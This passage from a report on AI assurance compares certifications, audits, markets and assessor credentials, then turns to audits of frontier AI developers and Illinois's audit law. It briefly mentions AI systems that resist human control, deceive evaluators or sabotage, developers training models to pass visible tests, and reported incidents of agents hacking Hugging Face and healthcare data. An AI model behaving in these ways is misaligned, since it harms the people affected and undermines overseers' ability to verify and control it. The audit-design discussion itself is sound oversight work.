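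The dates can differ too. Suppose a vendor's SOC 2 report covers January to December, and AIUC tests the agent every January, April, July and October. If the vendor switches to a new model in February, customers could use it for two months before AIUC tests it. The SOC 2 auditor might confirm that a manager approved the switch, but that wouldn't show how the new model behaves.

The AICPA's magazine describes the product as an "assurance certification". Three months earlier, AIUC had told the Financial Stability Board that "assurance" and "certification" should not be treated as synonyms. In AIUC's usage, certification ordinarily shows that something meets specified criteria, while assurance of a deployment evaluates whether the deployment's controls suit a defined use and work in that use. The vendor's certificate would therefore not show whether the retailer had connected the agent to its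 refund tool safely.

### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. It also arranges insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

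AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist presented insurance as an alternative to voluntary promises by AI companies and to government regulation, which he called hard to get right.

The argument has some force, since an ordinary certifier doesn't pay when a certified system fails. But according to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a partner insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on how large the losses are. So its incentive to be strict is weaker than if it paid the claims itself. That incentive also depends on the client buying insurance. When a certified agent has no policy, AIUC risks only its reputation if the agent fails. An insurer's losses may also never include the harm to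 customers who are wrongly refused refunds.

The process also creates a conflict of interest, because AIUC helps clients fix their gaps and then tests the result. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. This protects the independence of the audit, but not of AIUC's technical tests.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". An accreditation body sits above the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, but no body sits above AIUC for AIUC-1.

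### Agreed-upon-procedures reports

A company with one specific question can buy an agreed-upon-procedures report, which gives findings without an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises such engagements for AI systems, covering accuracy, bias and governance.

Suppose an accountant draws 500 refunds at random from the 4,000 that the refund agent issued in March, compares them with the returns policy, and finds that 13 were improper. The accountant reports only "13 of 500". The insurer can then calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 4.1% on the share of refunds that were improper. The retailer's ceiling of 0.5% of conversations equals 5% of refunds, so the finding supports the retailer's claim for March.

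The insurer has to do this calculation itself, and decide whether 500 refunds were enough and whether the accountant checked the right things. If it wants someone else to take responsibility for the conclusion, it needs an attestation report on the refund claim itself. Sensiba advertises "third-party validation", and a buyer might expect a conclusion that the report doesn't contain.

The findings cover only the items and dates in the report, which has no period of validity. The accountant repeats the tests only if the client pays for them again.

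### Product tests

Some firms, such as BSI, sell tests of the algorithms and datasets themselves. The tester examines a particular version of a model or dataset against agreed measures, such as a model's error rate for each age group. A buyer can learn more about the system's behaviour from such a test than from a management certificate. But the result applies only to the version and conditions tested, and the test needs repeating when either changes.

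A buyer should also check what the tester's accreditation covers. A firm's accreditation to certify management systems doesn't extend to its product tests, because accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025.

### EU conformity assessment

Once the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act take effect, providers of high-risk systems will have to show that their systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. The retailer probably wouldn't need an assessment for its refund agent.

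For most Annex III uses, including hiring and education, the provider assesses itself and no outside review is required. It checks its quality management system, technical file and design process, then signs a declaration of conformity.

Biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition, have stricter rules. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or the European Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical file. For AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, the provider follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

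A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in regulated products. A self-assessment has no set expiry date. Either way, a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

Both routes lead to the same CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can tell which route was used. A hiring tool without a number may still comply with the law, but the buyer has only the provider's own claim to rely on. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace either route.

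### Comparison of the products

The row for the joint offering assumes that the accountants and AIUC keep their present roles after the pilot.

| Product | Object | Criteria | Method | Issuer | Validity | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Certification body | Three years | Surveillance audit every year |
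| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Design of a company's controls | AICPA criteria | Review of system description and controls | Accounting firm | One date | None required |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Design and operation of controls | AICPA criteria | As Type 1, plus samples from the period | Accounting firm | A stated past period | Usually a new report each year |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI agent | AIUC-1 | Control audit, adversarial tests | AIUC | 12 months | Technical tests every quarter |
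| AICPA and AIUC offering (pilot) | A company's controls and its agent | AICPA criteria and AIUC-1 | SOC 2 examination, control audit, adversarial tests | Accounting firm for SOC 2; AIUC for the certificate | As for SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | Technical tests every quarter |
| Agreed-upon-procedures report | Whatever the client and accountant agree | No overall pass mark | Agreed tests | Accounting firm | Dates tested | Only if the client orders it |
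| Product test | One version of a model or dataset | Agreed measures | Technical tests | Testing firm | Version tested | After a change |
| EU self-assessment | High-risk AI system | AI Act | Provider's internal check | Provider | No set expiry | After a substantial change |
| EU notified-body assessment | High-risk AI system | AI Act | Outside review of quality system and technical file | Notified body | Up to four or five years | Periodic audits; after a substantial change |

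## The market for assurance and the qualifications of assessors

Once the retailer knows which report its insurer wants, it has to find someone competent to produce the report. Sellers range from accounting firms to start-ups, and anyone in Britain can call themselves an AI assessor without a licence. All figures for the retailer below are invented.

### Who sells assurance

| Seller | Main products | Examples | What the retailer might get |
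|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Signed reports on claims and controls | PwC, Schellman, Sensiba | An attestation report on the refund claim |
| Certification bodies | Management-system certificates | BSI | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Testing specialists | Evaluations, adversarial tests | Advai, Resaro | 3,000 sampled and scored conversations |
| Software vendors | Tools that track controls and evidence | Credo AI, Vanta | A system for its inventory and risk register |
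| Non-profits | Research, test methods, some evaluations | AI Verify Foundation, METR | Free guidance on testing |

The categories overlap, since Schellman also certifies management systems and BSI also tests algorithms. Software is probably the easiest of these products to mistake for assurance, because a dashboard of passed checks looks like an assessor's conclusion even though nobody independent has reached one. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

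The largest accounting firms entered the market early but cautiously. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that firms including Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance on AI systems. PwC had already worked as a tester in Singapore's pilot. By 2026 smaller accounting firms were selling specific products, such as Schellman's audits of AI agents and Sensiba's agreed-upon procedures, and in October the American accountants' professional body began piloting its joint offering with AIUC.

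Accounting firms also publish surveys in which executives say they want outside checks on their AI. These firms sell such checks, so they have an interest in reporting demand, and executives can say they want them without committing to buy. Signed contracts and insurance discounts would be much better evidence of demand.

### How large the British market is

DSIT counted 524 companies operating in Britain's AI assurance market. It put the market's gross value added at £1.01 billion in 2024 and its workforce at about 12,500. Its narrower count is 161 UK-based assurance firms. DSIT also says that third-party providers are a relatively small part of the market, so the number of independent assessors is well below 524.

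Gross value added is smaller than sales because it excludes the cost of goods and services a company buys in, leaving roughly wages plus profits. The British figures work out at about £81,000 of gross value added per worker and 24 workers per company, though a few large firms could account for much of the total.

Analysts usually estimate the size of the AI assurance market by deciding which activities count as assurance, searching company records and websites for firms that do them, and judging how much of each firm's business to include. The last step matters most for big, diversified firms. Suppose a consultancy has 2,000 British staff. If an analyst attributes 2% of its work to AI assurance, the firm adds 40 workers and about £3.2 million to the estimate, but at 5% the same firm adds 100 workers and £8.1 million.

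The forecast is less certain. DSIT says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. At 20% a year, the market would reach only about £7.5 billion. The barriers are to the use of AI in general, so the forecast assumes both that companies will adopt much more AI and that they will pay someone to check it.

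Even the market's supporters quote different figures. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from BCS, the British professional body for IT, repeats the £18.8 billion figure, but in it a director of the technology trade body techUK says the market could grow sixfold over the next decade. That would bring it to about £6 billion, a third of the other figure. She may have been using an older estimate. Both organisations were still quoting the 2024 market size in June 2026, so the sector's most cited figures are two years old and predate most of the products described above.

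### Who buys it, and why

According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), demand comes mainly from heavily regulated or safety-critical sectors, such as defence, finance, health and education. Investors ask for assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and procurement teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) describes insurers as "beginning to price for it". techUK is a trade body representing companies that would gain from a larger market, and it gives no figures for premiums or contracts.

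Procurement may be the strongest of these forces, since most organisations buy their AI. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a techUK paper on services such as energy, water and transport, calls the buying decision a valuable checkpoint and argues that reusable evidence would save money for both buyers and vendors. Suppose 50 retailers use the same model and each spends £5,000 testing its resistance to hidden instructions, for a total of £250,000. The vendor could instead commission one thorough test for £40,000 and share the results. Each retailer would still have to test its own agent with its own returns policy.

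Public buyers can also use standards to put definite requirements in their contracts. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when a member of Parliament asked about independent security testing in government purchases of AI, the minister pointed to EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI developers and deployers.

Legal requirements create limited demand for outside assessors. The EU's AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses, New York City's audit law covers only hiring tools, and Illinois's covers only the largest AI developers. In Britain, BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says that no single regulatory requirement determines who within an organisation is responsible for AI assurance, and that practice varies.

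Organisations also seek assurance because they fear a public failure. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Emma Logan of BCS said in a September speech that organisations were "becoming desperate for assurance". Logan referred to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents targeted the AI platform Hugging Face. On the day she spoke, the Australian government revealed that OpenAI agents had also hacked into a store of the country's healthcare data. Such incidents get a board's attention, but a frightened board may buy whatever assurance is available soonest.

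The retailer's decision shows how these motives combine. Its insurer offers £4,000 off the annual premium if an outside firm tests the refund agent, but the test costs £15,000, so the discount alone doesn't justify it. Then a kitchenware brand offers the retailer a contract worth £30,000 a year in profit, on condition that its AI systems are "independently assured". The contract would cover the cost of the test, but a £6,000 review of the retailer's policies might also meet the condition, because the clause doesn't specify what the assurance must cover. A better clause would require a test of the improper-refund rate across every channel, on the current version, with the upper bound stated. The quality of what assessors sell therefore depends partly on whether buyers know how to specify what they need.

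### Why the government started with people

DSIT's 2025 roadmap identifies four barriers to a good third-party assurance market. Customers can't easily judge the quality of assurance services. Assessors struggle to recruit people with the right mix of skills. Clients withhold information, for the reasons described earlier. There is too little joint research and investment to keep assurance methods up to date with AI.

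For the quality problem, DSIT compared three remedies.

| Remedy | What someone would check | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and conduct | Customers can see that a firm employs qualified people | Needs courses, qualifications and an agreed scope |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' work becomes more consistent | Slow, costly, and may fix a method too early |
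| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality | Internationally recognised mark of credibility | Few suitable standards; services vary too much |

DSIT distinguishes between certifying people and registering them. Certification gives someone the chance to develop expertise in a subject, while a registration body assesses their existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards. A register can also help enforce a code of conduct if the body that keeps it is willing to remove people who breach it.

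DSIT chose professionalisation for the near term, mainly because it thought the market too immature for process certification or accreditation. Process certification depends on technical standards that are new and not yet widely used. Certifying a method now might imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and a firm would find it harder to change the method later. DSIT also points to cyber security, where certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accreditation had similar problems, although DSIT thought certifying assurance firms' management systems might be feasible sooner.

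DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence and commitment as well as recognised specialisms. The department suggested starting with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature, and thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body.

Certifying people rather than processes is reasonable, but a certified assessor can still run a bad test. If a well-qualified assessor tries 200 conversations, finds no improper refunds and declares the retailer's claim proven, the fault is in the method, which only process certification would examine. Teams usually do assurance work, and a personal certificate can't show that the team has a statistician. However, a certified process for testing chatbots in 2024 might not have covered agents that issue refunds, whereas a competent person could have adapted.

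### What an assessor needs to know

DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute studied the skills of AI auditors as an example of what the wider profession needs. They found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and mitigations, legal and ethical compliance, and the relevant sector. Auditors must also be able to judge both a system's technical compliance and its effects on society. Governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical auditors need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems.

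Most of these skills already appear in Britain's occupational standards, but they are spread across the standards for other jobs, and no standard sets out the combination an AI auditor needs. Firms therefore train their own staff, partly because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. In-house training is hard on small firms, which must pay for it and may then lose the employee to a larger competitor.

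### What the consortium has produced

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other core members include the accreditation body UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. techUK runs an industry advisory group.

It has five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

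- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration
- requirements on the information assessors need from clients
- recommendations on data standards and international compatibility
- recommendations on how to build the profession, including whether to certify people or register them

BCS lists all of these as future work. In September, Logan still described the consortium's task as helping to build "some of the foundations" of an emerging profession. On 30 November, Buckley wrote that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway" but named no finished code, framework or map. Assessors therefore had no official British standard of competence to follow at the end of November, and the first year doesn't end until June 2027.

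The members have interests of their own. BCS offers AI qualifications and campaigns for professional registration, BSI sells certificates, and UKAS accredits certifiers. They know more than most about running such schemes, which is a good reason to include them, but their evidence in favour of a register deserves some caution. The Engineering Council reported a BCS survey in which 82% of respondents wanted IT professionals in high-impact AI roles to be registered and held to independent standards, and 75% said they would trust a professional more if that person were on a public register. Only 50% thought an independent body such as BCS should uphold the standards.

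The code will be voluntary, so it will have less effect on the assessors who most need one. It could still matter if buyers refuse to hire assessors who haven't signed it. The map of information requirements might be useful sooner, because an assessor could show it to the retailer at the first meeting and ask for the payments ledger without seeming unusually distrustful.

### What became of the £11 million

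The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the money seems to have been committed elsewhere before then. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a £10.5 million agreement with NPL, signed on 21 January 2026, to set up a centre for developing and checking AI tests. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded it without competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

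NPL calls the Centre for AI Measurement "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund" and says it will deliver the fund's objectives. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) also describes it as a central pillar of the fund. If the whole contract came out of the fund's £11 million, about £500,000 was left for everyone else before VAT. With VAT, the contract would exceed the fund by £1.6 million.

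The official statements don't quite settle this. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed the fund and the NPL centre as separate measures in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. A week earlier, a government answer in the House of Lords on support for assurance innovation had named the centre but not the fund (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026). OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the fund as active in July and described it as supporting pilots and prototypes. The likeliest reading is that a fund meant to be open to applicants mostly became a four-year contract with one laboratory.

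That may be a reasonable use of the money, because assessors lack agreed ways to measure AI systems and NPL is Britain's national authority on measurement. A small testing firm could benefit more from a reliable shared method than from a one-off grant. But the contract's performance targets are based on activity, such as at least three research outputs and three events a year. NPL could meet all of them without producing a test that an assessor would use.

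### What the new government kept

The roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister abolished DSIT. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and science went to an enlarged business department. The fact sheet doesn't mention AI assurance. Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear which department the consortium would come under.

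The programme has survived so far. Narayan, who launched the consortium, kept the AI brief and now attends cabinet in a role that spans the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to Buckley, by late November the consortium was still working and NPL had launched its centre.

More public money is going to AI security than to assurance. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, about 11 times the original assurance fund. The institute studies the most advanced models and develops technical standards. Some of that work will probably reach ordinary assessors eventually, but it isn't designed to help businesses such as retailers find a competent assessor.

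### What personal credentials test

In the meantime, an assessor can collect certificates from several professional bodies. They differ most in whom they admit.

| Credential | Entry requirement | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | An existing audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own CISA | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit techniques |
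| IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) | None | AI law, risk, and governance of development and use |
| BCS's Foundation Certificate in the Ethical Build of AI | None; an introductory qualification | Ethical principles and their use in building AI |
| Alliance for Data Science Professionals certification | Evidence of work in data science | Data science skills and professional practice |

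The AAIA is the qualification closest to an assessor's job, and its entry requirement means holders should already know how to gather evidence and write up a finding. That requirement also excludes a machine learning engineer who has spent five years testing language models but never qualified as an auditor. The AIGP is open to that engineer, and to a lawyer or a recent graduate. It suits someone who runs a governance programme, but it doesn't qualify anyone to measure a refund agent's error rate.

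ISACA and IAPP both use multiple-choice exams, which can test whether a candidate knows what a biased sample is but not whether they would notice one in a client's files. DSIT said in 2025 that the quality of existing certifications was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

A buyer can learn more from a short practical exercise. The retailer could give each candidate firm 1,000 scored website conversations, two of which contain improper refunds, and a payments ledger that includes refunds from the messaging app. It would then ask whether the records support the claim that fewer than 1 in 200 conversations contain an improper refund. A firm that answers "yes, the rate is 0.2%" has ignored the uncertainty, since the upper bound is 0.63%, above the claimed 0.5%. A firm that calculates the bound but doesn't ask about the unexplained refunds in the ledger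 has overlooked the messaging app. The exercise would take an afternoon, and the retailer should pay for the firms' time.

### Accountants or evaluators

Accountants have a good claim to lead the field. They already have rules on independence, evidence, record-keeping and the wording of conclusions, and a professional body can discipline a member who breaks them. Their firms carry insurance and can be sued. A testing start-up may do excellent work but close the following year, leaving an insurer that relied on its report with nobody to hold accountable. Accountants can also hire experts for the technical knowledge they lack, as they already do with valuers and actuaries.

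Technical evaluators reply that measurement is the hard part, and that accountants' procedures do little to solve it. Peter Thompson, NPL's chief executive, said at the consortium's launch that AI assurance depends on "trusted, scientifically robust ways of measuring" whether systems are safe and work as intended. An accountant who signs a report on the refund agent has to be able to tell whether an AI judge missed half the improper refunds. If they can't, hiring an expert doesn't solve the problem, because they can't judge the expert's work either. Professional membership doesn't guarantee care, as the trade in very fast SOC 2 reports has shown.

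Accountants and evaluators are each right about the other's weakness. An accountant would be more likely to insist on reconciling the conversations with the ledger, and might find the missing app that way, while an evaluator would be more likely to think of sending the system a doctored photograph. For a claim like the retailer's, the evaluator's skills are harder to replace, because a good evaluator can learn in a few months to document evidence and state a conclusion, while an accountant would need much longer to learn how language models fail.

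Competent practitioners who aren't accountants can use ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, if they follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own. Few testing firms have such rules, and no AI assurance body yet exists to enforce them. The consortium's code of ethics could be a start, but a voluntary code that isn't backed by inspections or the power to expel members would fall well short of what ISAE 3000 requires.

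## Audits of frontier AI developers

The retailer's refund agent runs on a model that another company trained. If that company is a frontier developer, one of those that train the most capable general-purpose models, a fault in its work could affect thousands of businesses. Its riskiest systems may also be ones it uses only internally, which an assessor would miss by testing only the model the retailer bought.

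### Why one product isn't enough

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and 47 co-authors, sets out how to audit an entire developer. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and could gain work if developers adopted such audits. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses the part they examined but reaches the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole.

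It is a mistake to audit only a developer's best-behaved system. A developer has many versions of its models at any time, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. It is also a mistake to assume that a model will behave the same way after the developer changes its filters, instructions or tools.

Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software breaks the task into innocent-looking steps. Finally, a developer may protect its public service well but fail to secure its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

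Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Governance includes who decides on releases and whether staff cut corners. Knowing this helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

Large training runs use a lot of hardware, so auditors can look for unreported runs through compute accounting, which compares the computing power a developer has with the uses it reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer runs 100,000 chips for a year, or 876 million chip-hours, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Illinois's new law, would need 10²⁶/(4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600), or about 69 million chip-hours, which is 8% of the total. If the developer's records explained 90% of its chip-hours, the other 10% could include a frontier training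 run. It could also be idle chips and bad bookkeeping, and the auditor would have to find out which. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically hard and that less intensive audits will probably have to take the company's word.

They also argue that an audit of a business built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model or system. That seems too strong for the retailer's claim, because an assessor can count improper refunds without knowing how the vendor secures its model weights. The argument is more convincing for rare, severe failures, which the retailer couldn't find by sampling its own conversations.

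### Four risks and eight principles

The proposal covers four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, fraud and help with making weapons. Unintended behaviour ranges from an agent that deletes important files to a system that resists human control. Information security covers theft of model weights or user data, and sabotage of models. The last category, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

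Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI, which excluded those with self-driving cars, and caused very significant harm. The comparison gives the categories limited support, because a public database is unlikely to include thefts or internal failures that companies have kept quiet. The proposal also leaves out broad social changes, such as the gradual loss of human skills.

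Its eight design principles are:

- **Risk scope:** cover all four categories, checking the developer's claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice.
- **Whole organisation:** judge the company as well as its individual models.
- **Levels of assurance:** tell readers how much confidence the audit supports.
- **Access:** give auditors confidential information, with protection against leaks.
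- **Continuous monitoring:** withdraw findings automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.
- **Independent experts:** disclose financial ties, and make people wait before moving between developers and auditors.
- **Rigour:** let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope if they find a problem.
- **Clarity:** publish a standard report, with a fuller version for the board and sometimes for regulators.

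The access principle is the hardest for developers to accept, because every outsider with access to the weights could leak them. But auditors need a version of the model without safeguards to find out the worst it could do. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on the developer's premises, and dividing sensitive material among several auditors. Companies already use similar "clean teams" in mergers, when a buyer needs to examine a rival's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have piloted secure enclaves, but so far only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

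The auditor needs secrecy too, because a developer that can watch the tests could train its next model to pass them.

Under the proposal, auditors would check faster-changing areas more often. They would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor how the publicly available service behaves.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor examined and how much they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates below highly uncertain.

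| Level | Access | Scope | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | One system, for weeks or a few months | Heavy | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, sampled training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Moderate: mostly direct evidence, but assumes that samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | $1 million or more |
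| AAL-3, high | All models, relevant staff and safety communications; detailed computing records | Whole company, for several years | Low: assumes that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Whole company, continuously | Very low | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |

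An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled attacker might still succeed, and the developer might have a more capable system that it didn't mention. An AAL-2 auditor could report that they repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules for that system, but they could still miss a problem in a department they hadn't sampled.

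At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any part of the company and follows major decisions as they happen. The remaining doubts mainly concern sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools, and dangers that nobody in the industry yet understands. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

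The level describes only the strength of the evidence, not how well the company did. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. A company that advertises only that it was "audited to AAL-2" would therefore leave out the result.

The name of the lowest level, "limited assurance" (AAL-1), could also mislead readers. Accountants use the same term, but an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues accept that such work wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it still provides more evidence than a developer's own assessment.

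They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, AAL-3 "possibly" by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. But they also described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible with existing methods, so the dates for those two levels look more like hopes than forecasts.

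### What outside evaluators do now

Most work by outside evaluators up to December 2025 fell short even of AAL-1, according to a survey by Brundage and colleagues. Most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer gets. They tested what models could do and, increasingly, whether models tended to deceive people, but rarely examined a developer's safety culture, its decision-making or the controls around its models. They typically tested a system once, under a confidential contract, and the developer had a large say in the timing, the scope and what the evaluators could publish.

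Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed the safety work behind OpenAI's gpt-oss model, whose weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. They have plenty of expertise but little independence, since each is judging a competitor that will judge it in return.

Government testers have also had some early access. Before release, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems that developers then fixed.

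METR's investigation of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, described earlier, is a different kind of work because it starts from what went wrong in practice. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident. Although this is only one case, it supports the argument that companies search their own files more carefully when an outsider will read them.

### Illinois's annual audit

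Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already regulated large AI developers, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

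The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. The duty applies to a developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model, including later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A company that newly meets both tests has at least 90 days before the duty applies.

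These thresholds are easy to check but could miss dangerous systems. A start-up with revenue of $400 million would not need an audit, however powerful its model. The audit would also not cover a model that a large developer had trained efficiently with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability because a model's risks are more closely related to what it can do than to the computing power used to train it. But capability is harder to write into a law, because two tests may rank the same models differently.

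The act covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover emotional dependence on a chatbot or improper refunds.

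#### What the auditor checks

From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. Every year, an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied with these duties.

The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, so the auditor will largely compare the company with its own promises. A developer that promises little could therefore pass more easily than one that sets itself strict rules. The framework is public, which offers some protection because outsiders can criticise a weak one. The developer must also justify any material change within 30 days, and the auditor must assess its internal controls in detail.

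The act requires the audit to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues found that standards for assessing frontier AI were still at an early stage. The act doesn't specify who decides which practices are best, or whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have followed the law.

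A defender of the act could reply that accountants' general rules on planning, evidence and independence apply to almost any subject, and that the act's reference to best practices lets technical methods improve without a new law. Auditors also have until 2028 to develop those methods. The act's competence requirements include experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm without it would not qualify.

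#### Independence, access and publication

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would presumably be disqualified. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether large consulting fees from the developer would also disqualify a firm. Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules, with cooling-off periods and a spread of clients at AAL-2, and payment from someone other than the developer at AAL-3.

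The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require auditors to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for model weights, but if a developer applied them to meeting minutes, the auditor would have trouble keeping evidence for a finding the developer later disputed.

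The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and describe the methods and the information reviewed. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to make public a redacted copy and a general summary. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act, are also entitled only to a redacted version.

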